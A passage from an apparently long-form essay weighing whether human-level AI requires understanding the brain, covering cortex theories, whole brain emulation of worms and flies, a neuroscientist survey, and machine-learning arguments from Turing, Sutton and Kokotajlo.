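This argument is a good answer to Koch's ten million years and to much of the complexity brake, because both concern complete explanations. But it depends on the cortex being uniform, which critics give good reason to doubt. Myers notes that every pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, has its own shape and connections. The Skepticblog post adds that the grids of the primary visual cortex are a poor guide to the regions that handle abstract thought, where nobody can say how a pattern of connections represents a word. Byrnes could answer that learning produces these differences. That is plausible for the strengths of synapses, but the broad wiring between regions is partly in place before birth, and nobody knows how much of the cortex's ability depends on it.

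### A sudden advance

Byrnes makes a much more dramatic forecast from the same premises. He expects large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to fall short of human-level AI however much their makers improve them. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which he thinks gives them human knowledge quickly but not the brain's way of working things out from scratch. He believes the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that these models lack.

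Once researchers find that core, Byrnes expects them to need only a little more work, perhaps zero to thirty person-years, to turn a method that looks irrelevant into one that far exceeds people. He guesses that this would take at most two years and that a single gaming graphics card could do the training. One of his reasons is that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the brain's details. Engineers cannot use most of them now, but once they knew the general outline, they could quickly look up whatever they were missing.

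A commenter on the essay objected that the first working version of a new method is usually bad. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can do large parts of AI research. Engineers might also combine early versions with language models, which would make the change more gradual. The commenter added that the core ideas of language models would fit into a thirty-page guide, but making them useful still took years. The history of engineering supports this objection, which is a good reason to doubt that the advance will be sudden but not to doubt that the principles are few.

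### Hawkins on the cortex and Marblestone on reward

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded Numenta to study the cortex, has proposed a theory of what the repeated module does. He starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 suggestion that every area of the cortex runs the same basic procedure and that areas differ mainly in what they are connected to. Experiments on ferrets give Mountcastle's suggestion some support. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound, the cells there came to respond to visual features such as the angle of a line.

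In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that the cortex contains about 150,000 columns, and that each one learns models of whole objects. When a person touches a coffee cup with one finger, a column that receives signals from the fingertip tracks the finger's location on the cup and stores what is felt there, such as a rim or a handle. As the finger moves, the column narrows down the possible objects. If several fingers touch the cup, several columns can combine their results and identify it at once. Hawkins bases this account of tracking on grid cells, neurons in an older part of the brain that help an animal keep track of its position in a room. He supposes that every column has something similar, but there is little evidence for this.

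Advocates of a repeated module in the cortex disagree about what it is. Kurzweil counts about a billion copies, Byrnes 100 million and Hawkins 150,000. The counts differ partly because they refer to structures of different sizes, but an engineer who wanted to copy the module would need to know which structure it is.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research non-profit Convergent Research, thinks the missing piece lies mostly outside the cortex. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI researchers have concentrated on how systems learn and neglected the rewards that guide learning in the brain. Engineers usually train a model towards a simple goal, such as predicting the next word. Evolution, he suggested, gave the brain many built-in signals that steer learning towards what matters for survival. For example, an inborn circuit might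 make a child flinch at a small, scuttling shape. The cortex learns to predict when that circuit will react, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to make the person tense.

The idea fits the genome calculation well, because a short rule about what to reward can shape a lifetime of learning, but it fits less well with Byrnes's optimism, although Marblestone borrows from his work. In his earlier essay, Byrnes was least confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where he locates these inborn responses. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499, so it may have no simple explanation. Byrnes thinks engineers can build human-level AI without understanding most human instincts, though he wants to understand them to make it safe. If Marblestone is right that the reward signals are essential to the brain's abilities, engineers may have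 to explain the circuits that Byrnes expects to be hardest to understand.

### The forecasts and their results

In April 2010 Terrence Sejnowski, who leads a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, published *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, an optimistic survey of the field. Sejnowski (2010) wrote that the first results of reverse-engineering the brain might arrive within a decade and that this was "becoming increasingly plausible". He pointed to new ways of recording from many neurons at once and to the steady growth of computing power. Two rival researchers gave firm dates. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, had said in 2009 that his field could build a human brain in ten years. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's cat-scale brain simulation, predicted that a supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human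 brain in real time by 2019.

Modha and Markram disagreed about what counts as a simulation. Modha used very simple neurons so that he could simulate a great many, while Markram reproduced neurons' branches and chemical channels in detail and called Modha's work a hoax. Sejnowski observed that neither model had senses or muscles, and that the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour.

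Horgan took that observation as an argument against Sejnowski's own forecast. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, he compared the simulations to the planes that islanders in Melanesia built from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right shape but could not fly. He argued that without the neural code, modellers do not know which details to include. Bray made a similar case when he debated Sejnowski at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Baker reports in *Singularity* that Bray spent half an hour on how a single cell works and what was still unknown about it, then asked how anyone could model a machine on something they did not understand. Sejnowski replied that an incomplete model is useful because it shows researchers what is missing.

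The critics were right about the dates. No supercomputer ran a human-sized model in real time by 2019, and the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to launch with European Union money in 2013, ended ten years later without a working artificial brain. Sejnowski did better with another prediction in the same article, that machines with cognitive abilities would include cars that drive better than people. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their makers built them mainly with sensors, maps and machine learning, before neuroscientists could explain how a driver's brain works.

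Kurzweil's record is mixed in a similar way. In 2001 he expected that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match a brain by 2020, and that the software would exist around 2030. A $1,000 graphics card in 2020 could perform at most a few hundred trillion operations a second, less than the one quadrillion that Horgan gave as a minimum for the brain in his reply to Sejnowski. The date for the software could still prove about right, but probably because of language models, which do not come from the region-by-region study of the brain that Kurzweil described.

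He also said in 2010 that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. As the Skepticblog post pointed out, "basic" is vague enough for him to claim success at almost any time. By a stricter standard, the forecast is far from being met, with only a few years left. Byrnes, who thinks the principles are easier to find than many neuroscientists believe, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows how the cortex works. He found dozens of theories of its layers that contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He hopes nobody finds out how the cortex works until there is a much better plan for making brain-like AI safe.

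By 2025, Monty, the software written by Hawkins's group, had learned to recognise 77 household objects in simulation from very few examples, by moving a sensor over them. This is evidence that his procedure can work for objects. Hawkins believes the same procedure can handle language and mathematics, but there is not yet evidence of this from Monty.

Byrnes gave his own estimate in 2025 as "probably 5 to 25 years", so his range starts in 2030. Language models' results in mathematics already cast doubt on his claim about them. Byrnes (2026) defends it in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, arguing that language models absorb what people have worked out and add a little to it. He notes that mathematicians can follow the new proofs quickly using concepts they already have. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and Go and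 within 72 hours had surpassed everything that people had learned about them over centuries.

He admits that he finds it hard to predict from this view what language models will be unable to do, which makes the view hard to test. If a model proves a famous theorem, he can reply that it relied on ideas from human textbooks, but human mathematicians rely on them too. His 2025 essay makes a claim that is easier to test, because a single counterexample would refute it. He wrote that no language model would ever be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help.

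## The argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Kurzweil and Byrnes hope to find the brain's principles and write new programs that use them. Advocates of whole brain emulation propose to skip that step by scanning a particular brain and simulating its parts on a computer accurately enough that the copy behaves as the original would. In his reply to Allen, Cannon wrote of brains, "We need only scan and model them." A monk who knows no Greek can copy a Greek manuscript letter by letter, and anyone who reads Greek can understand the copy. But the monk must know which marks are letters and which are stains, and much of the argument about emulation is over how hard it is to make the equivalent distinction in a brain.

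*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out the standard plan, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up after a workshop at Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which has to produce the right outward results, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would contain the memory, if the writer still had it.

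### The roadmap

Slightly simplified, the plan has six steps:

1. Preserve the brain, using chemicals that fix its fine structure in place.
2. Slice it and image the slices. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, so the microscope has to show details of about 5 nanometres.
3. Trace the wiring. Software lines up the images, corrects distortions, follows each fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses.
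4. Infer how each part behaves, including how strong each synapse is and how easily each neuron fires.
5. Run the model on a computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.
6. Check its behaviour against the original's.

The first three steps are measurement on an enormous scale. A technician can follow a fibre through ten thousand slices without knowing what the circuit is for. The fourth and fifth steps require a theory of the brain's parts, because somebody has to supply equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how synapses change with experience. The last step requires some knowledge of the whole brain, because nobody can test a copy without knowing what the original would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", but they expect it to require far less than a full understanding of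 how the brain produces thought.

Anyone copying a brain also needs to know how detailed the copy has to be. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring its electrons, because the movements of individual electrons don't affect the result. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the computer, and they concede that emulation would be infeasible if it isn't. Most people at their workshop thought the right level lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each small part of a cell.

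The computing power needed depends heavily on how much detail is copied. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking network the size of a human brain needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. A model with the electrical detail of each neuron divides the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments and allows a thousand operations for each one, 10,000 times a second, which makes 10²². Adding the chemistry brings the total to 10²⁵. They concluded that computers could run a human brain before mid-century if the electrical detail is enough. Under the faster of their price trends, a $1 million machine would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2019. A supercomputer first passed that rate on the standard test in 2022, only three years later, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

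### Forty years with the worm

The roadmap proposes starting with small animals. The smallest popular candidate is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing fibres by hand on printed images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses. A laptop can easily simulate a network of that size, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm.

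OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but it does not reproduce the real animal's ability to learn or to navigate by smell and temperature. A later model, BAAIWorm (2024), wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, but its makers could check their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five representative cells. They grouped the other neurons with these five and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. This is good modelling, but the result is partly fitted to the worm's activity, whereas the roadmap calls for a copy built from measured parts.

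A 2023 experiment helps explain why the wiring has not been enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them.

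Critics of emulation often cite the worm, and forty years is a long time to go without a working copy. But some of the difficulty is peculiar to this animal. Most of its neurons do not fire spikes, and they are tiny and hard to record from in a body that keeps bending. Few people have tried, either, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The worm shows that a wiring diagram is not enough by itself to produce a working copy, but this does not mean that no copy is possible.

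### Flies that walk, groom and play Doom

Progress with the fruit fly has been faster. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome (the map of neurons and their connections) of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. AI did most of the tracing, and correcting it took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model the same year. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. The team fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, adjusting it until activating the fly's sugar sensors produced the right response in a neuron that extends the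 mouthparts. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct.

This is the best evidence so far that copying can work. The model combined a crude theory of the parts with an accurate map, and it predicted what circuits would do without being programmed to feed or groom. (Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, which gives the figure.) However, the tests concerned feeding and grooming, which depend on fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it has no hunger, hormones or learning.

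Janne Lappalainen and colleagues filled in the missing numbers differently, in a model of the fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons. They kept the measured wiring and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect movement in film scenes. The model's cells then behaved much like the real ones, including those that respond to movement in one direction. But the method works only because the team already knew what problem the circuit solves. Their partial understanding of the whole circuit made up for a poor theory of its cells, and emulation was supposed to make that kind of understanding unnecessary.

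In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that finds food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross's claim that it was the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system, in which a program passes taste and touch signals to Shiu's brain model every 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain, and sends the results to a simulated body. The team chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company calls the simulated visual activity "decorative"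 because it hardly affects what the fly does.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, as saying that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in the same way. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The criticism rules out treating the walking as evidence of a copied brain. It applies less to the feeding and grooming, which the connectome model triggers and which Shiu's team had already tested against real flies.

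The same problem came up again in September, when Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord as well as the brain. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that the map has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days, programmers had connected it to Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Leong thought these demonstrations confirmed the map's practical value. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at how they worked and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run all the way from sensation to action, and the Beat Saber fly had learned one song and made little use of what it saw.

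The network in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the fly's wiring but has an adjustable strength for every connection. After training, it can add numbers such as 38 and 45. Flies can't do that, so the ability came from the training. Two other papers from the autumn deal more directly with the difficulty of telling what the wiring contributes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) leaves out the training, and *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tests claims about what wiring explains against the physiology that nobody has measured. A convincing emulation will need controls like these, because a flexible network can learn to imitate an animal without copying its brain.

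### Scaling up to a person

In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The sample contains 57,000 cells, about 16,000 of them neurons, and 150 million synapses. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). By the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres. Imaging all of it in the same way would produce 1.4 million × 1.4 petabytes, or about two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar range, 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods reduce such images up to 128-fold, which would bring two billion terabytes down to about 16 million. The same scaling underestimates the number of neurons. Multiplying 16,000 by 1.4 million gives 22 billion, only a quarter of the true number,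 because most of the brain's neurons are packed into the cerebellum, which takes up little space.

Cost is harder to estimate because it is falling so fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with 20 electron microscopes running for five of those years, and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the report's authors, now puts the whole job at about five years and $100 million. Researchers can swell the tissue to twenty times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can see the details, label each neuron with its own combination of colours, and leave most of the checking to AI.

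Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,800 times the volume, so if somebody does, mapping a human brain with the same methods would cost between $120 billion and $280 billion. The upper figure is roughly what the Apollo programme cost in today's money. The first three steps of the roadmap are therefore expensive but imaginable, and further savings are likely.

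### What a scan leaves out

Allen and Greaves doubted the fourth step. Electron microscopes show the shape and size of a synapse but reveal little about the molecules that determine how it behaves. Cannon replied that scanners would eventually record function as well as structure, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging, which produces most pictures of "active" brain regions. This is a poor example, because such scanners cannot pick out single neurons or spikes. Methods that can distinguish neurons in a living mouse cover about a million at once, roughly 1 per cent of its brain. No team has simultaneously recorded even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons in enough detail to see individual spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to rule this out in mammals for the foreseeable future.

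A better reply than Cannon's is that researchers could measure everything in small animals, by activating neurons one at a time, recording the responses, and then preserving the same animal and labelling its molecules. If they found reliable rules for predicting a synapse's behaviour from its appearance, they could apply those rules to a scan of a larger brain whose activity nobody had recorded. In the fly, only about one pair of neurons in 10,000 has a direct connection, so the number of measurements might be manageable. The rules would be a theory of the brain's parts and would not explain how a fly decides anything. The plan is reasonable, but Sandberg and Bostrom named finding such rules as a milestone in 2008, and the 2025 report still lists it as unsolved.

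The copy might not need to be exact. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated millions of versions of a small circuit from the stomach of a lobster or crab, and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. An emulation might therefore work despite many small errors. But this makes mistakes harder to detect, since a model with the wrong settings can match the recordings and then go wrong in an untested situation.

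Steven Rose argued that anyone reading the cerebroscope's recording of his brain would need to know his life history and his social surroundings, such as whether terrorists had recently attacked a bus. This is persuasive about mind-reading, but an emulation does not require anyone to read the recording. Rose's narrow escape from a bus in childhood affects how he sees buses today only because it left some physical trace in him. If the copy includes that trace, it should react as he does, whether or not an observer knows why.

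Rose's remaining objection is that the trace may lie somewhere the scanner does not record. He suspects that the brain also processes information through genes and hormones, at scales above and below neurons and synapses. The body may matter too. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of how the fly's nervous system interacts with its body. The map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a copy would need only the brain and some parts of the body. Including more of the body would make the copy harder to produce, but not impossible in principle.

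Miguel Nicolelis thinks copying a brain is impossible. He argues that the brain is not computable because its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. But weather is also nonlinear and unpredictable more than a few weeks ahead, and meteorologists simulate it every day. A simulated storm soon drifts away from the real one but remains a realistic storm. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for the same drift in a copied brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so no copy would match its original spike for spike for long. But real brains are noisy too, and people remain recognisably themselves, so the copy only has to behave as the original might have done.

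"Not computable" has a stricter meaning in mathematics, where it describes problems that no program could solve even with unlimited time. Nicolelis would have to show that brains do something that is not computable in this sense, and that it affects behaviour, to rule out emulation in principle. Showing that brains are unpredictable is not enough. He could still be right in practice, because a computable process can need more computing power than anyone will ever have.

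### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Thirty-three were among the researchers invited because they had published on the physical basis of memory, a response rate of 12 per cent. The other 279 were among the people invited because they were listed in the abstracts of a large computational neuroscience conference, a response rate of 7 per cent. About a quarter of those who started the survey did not finish it.

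In the survey, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that lasting memories consist mainly of changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of synapses, rather than of finer molecular details. They agreed much less about what someone would have to measure to read a memory. They also estimated how likely it was that an animal's brain, if a chemical method had preserved it perfectly, would still hold enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

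Respondents also answered two questions about whether a perfect structural map could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from the same animal. The difference fits the argument about synapses, since many respondents evidently doubted that structure alone would reveal how the parts behave.

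Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents for the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated the brain of each of three species. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

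The human dates are rough. Respondents had to pick from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, and those with expertise in memory or in modelling neurons gave similar odds to the rest that a preserved brain would keep its memories. The low response rates might also have favoured people with strong views, although the invitation did not mention emulation. Still, the survey is better evidence than the opinions of a few famous neuroscientists, and it contradicts both Nicolelis and Kurzweil. Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. But the median respondent expects a worm emulation by 2045, whereas Kurzweil expects the singularity that year.

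### Uploading and AI

Emulation could lead to a singularity by producing human-level AI or by uploading particular people, which would require a more accurate copy. A copy that learned and reasoned like a typical human would count as human-level AI even if it had lost all the donor's memories. Uploading a person would require keeping those memories, along with the habits and feelings that make the person recognisable. Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as separate levels of success, and human-level AI might come well before uploading. Either would require a working model of a whole human brain, which present methods are far from producing.

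The neuroscientists' dates could be too late. They gave them in autumn 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, and AI has already removed much of the human labour from tracing neurons. More capable systems could write better models and plan experiments, but no system, however capable, can recover synaptic properties that preservation destroyed or the microscope did not record.

This help would also change the order of events. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that AI might overtake emulation. The Asimov Press essay explains that its author took up brain emulation mainly in the hope of giving AI human values, but is now less sure that it would help, given how quickly AI is developing. He expects a human emulation within the next few decades, much sooner than the median neuroscientist does, but even that would probably be too late to start a singularity by 2045. Anyone who forecasts one by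 then has to rely on AI built in some other way, with uploading as a possible result of the singularity rather than its cause.

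## The argument that learning can produce the programs without any theory

Advocates of machine learning reject the assumption behind the requirement for a theory of the brain, that people can only build a program they already understand. They argue that a computer can search for a program by making small changes and keeping those that help. The search may produce a program that nobody could have written and nobody can explain. If so, engineers could reach human-level AI before neuroscientists understand how the cortex works.

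### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) came to this idea by estimating how long it would take to write an intelligent program by hand. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass as human in a typed conversation, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a quicker method.

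Turing's alternative was to write a program like a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program would be short. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected faster progress than evolution had made, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

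Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone teach slowly, because each one carries very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine would also need other channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language.

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that many different solutions would probably work. He said the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

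### Learning with one weight and with billions

Most machine learning now works by gradient descent. A program with one adjustable number, called a weight, can illustrate this. The program multiplies its input by the weight. Suppose the input is 2, the target output is 3 and the weight starts at 0.5. The output is 1, which is 2 too low, and squaring that difference gives an error of 4.

The computer then works out the slope, which is how fast the error changes as the weight changes. For a weight *w* the error is (2*w* − 3)², so the slope is 4(2*w* − 3), or −8 at the starting weight. The minus sign means raising the weight will reduce the error. The computer multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The output rises to 2.6 and the error falls to 0.16. A second step takes the weight to 1.46 and the output to 2.92, and further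 steps bring the weight closer to the correct value, 1.5. A step size of 0.3 would have been too big, because the first step would have taken the output to 5.8, further from the target than before.

The computer reached the answer, 1.5, without anyone supplying it. The same rule works with billions of weights, moving each a little in the direction that reduces the error. When engineers train a language model, they use a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the target. The error is large if the model gave that word a low probability.

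With so many weights, however, finding the slopes is much harder. The effect of each weight depends on the others, and measuring the slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take billions of runs for every step. Engineers instead use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error and finds all the slopes with roughly as much computation as a few runs. The search is feasible despite the astronomical number of possible programs because the computer follows the slopes and tries only a tiny fraction of them. The slopes do not guarantee the best possible program, but with large networks they usually lead to one that works well.

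The result is also much harder to understand. A weight of 1.5 in the small program means "multiply by one and a half", but a single weight in a large network rarely means anything by itself.

In both cases, people still choose the examples, the measure of error and the form of the program, and learning only finds the numbers within that form. Suppose the small program also has to turn 4 into 5. No single weight fits both examples, because the first needs 1.5 and the second needs 1.25. If the programmer also lets the program add a constant, it can learn to multiply by 1 and add 1, which fits both examples exactly.

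### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, thinks people should build as little of their own knowledge as possible into AI programs. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that during seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge.

In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess were dismayed, and some objected that people do not play that way. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds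 and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Sutton found the same pattern in machine vision.

He attributes this to computing becoming much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Building knowledge into a program therefore helps during the project, but later makes it harder to use methods that could take advantage of the extra computing power.

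Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because minds are complicated. Sutton agrees that they are, calling their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but he concludes that researchers should stop writing those contents into programs and build only the search and learning methods that can discover them.

Sutton's history is good evidence against programming expertise by hand, but the knowledge researchers built into the losing programs was mostly about chess, Go and speech, or about how they believed they themselves thought. Very little was neuroscience. Byrnes's plan to find the cortex's learning rules and let a machine learn everything else is consistent with the bitter lesson. Sutton's cases show that engineers have often succeeded without such rules, but they don't show that the rules would be useless.

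The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, where he argued that learning still needs human ingenuity, but in a different place. The networks that label photographs owe much of their success to a design, chosen by people, that treats an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also collect and label the training images. When they leave something out, the network can fail badly. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thought no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red.

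Brooks is right that somebody has to make these choices, but few of them require a theory of the brain. An engineer can know that a cat is still a cat on the left side of a photograph without knowing how the visual cortex recognizes it there. Language models have also reduced the need for labels, since the target is the next word in a text, which the writer has already supplied.

His complaint about the quantity of data is harder to answer. A network may need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful, so learning works best when examples are plentiful or a computer can generate them, as in Go. It may work much less well for jobs in which each attempt takes a year and few attempts have been recorded.

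### Evolution as a search

Evolution is the only search known to have produced human-level intelligence, and Chalmers based one of his arguments for AI on evolution. One objection is that evolution may have been lucky. Only intelligent beings can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it didn't on a trillion others.

*Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an overview of responses to Chalmers's paper, describes how Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom answered this objection. They combined arguments about probability with cases in which separate branches of life evolved similar abilities, and concluded that human-level intelligence on a planet like Earth is not exceedingly improbable. Crows and chimpanzees, for example, both make tools, although their last common ancestor lived about 300 million years ago. Such cases are good evidence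 that animal cleverness is not a fluke, but weaker evidence about the final step to human-level intelligence, which happened only once.

No company can repeat evolution, which took billions of years and vast numbers of animals, but natural selection is an inefficient way to search. An animal's life yields little information about which of its genes were useful, whereas gradient descent uses each batch of examples to estimate how changing each weight would affect the model's error. A language model also learns from text that people wrote, so its makers benefit from the results of human evolution and culture without having to explain either.

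### Birds and aircraft

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that our poor understanding of the brain is almost no evidence about when AI will arrive. He imagined a sceptic of the late 1800s listing everything that nobody understood about birds, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping, how they steer without crashing, and whether the tiny eddies between their feathers matter. The sceptic would have been right about much of this, yet aircraft were only a few years away.

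The brain's complexity is evidence that AI is difficult only if brains would look simpler in a world where AI was easy. Kokotajlo thinks they would look the same. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, natural selection would still have favoured intricate ways of saving neurons, because a brain that size would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would provide more experience but also more risk of being eaten, so instincts would still have evolved to replace some of the learning. Engineers with a data centre can make a network bigger and train it for longer without facing these problems.

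Kokotajlo also argued that the sceptic has to show that AI needs some feature of the brain and that engineers will not find a way to provide it soon. His best candidate is the ability to learn from few examples. A system that learns slowly could still drive a lorry, but the world might change before it learned to run a company. He considered this a good argument but was not yet convinced by it.

He believed that the important variable for flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. After writing half a draft, he and an assistant collected data on old engines and found that they matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at around the time the Wright brothers flew. He concluded that progress in engines determined the decade of the first flight, and that insight and experiment determined who made it.

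The obvious objection is that the Wrights had some theory. According to *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, an online essay, they studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested their ideas in wind tunnels. A strong engine was not enough to fly. Their rival Samuel Langley had a 52-horsepower engine in 1903, against their 12, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before they flew.

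But the Wrights' theory was about wings and control, and they could use it without explaining how a bird's nervous system keeps it steady. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of learning, and engineers have part of one. They know how to calculate the slopes and roughly how performance improves with more data and bigger networks. Langley's failure also fits Kokotajlo's claim about decades, because the Wrights succeeded so soon afterwards.

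Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging comparison. Physicists worked out the main reactions that power the Sun in the 1930s, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. Flight may also be an unusually easy case, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately. Kokotajlo himself called the history of flight weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, and wanted someone to study other inventions with natural counterparts. His argument is more useful for rebutting the claim that advanced AI is far off because the brain is poorly understood than for forecasting.

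### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

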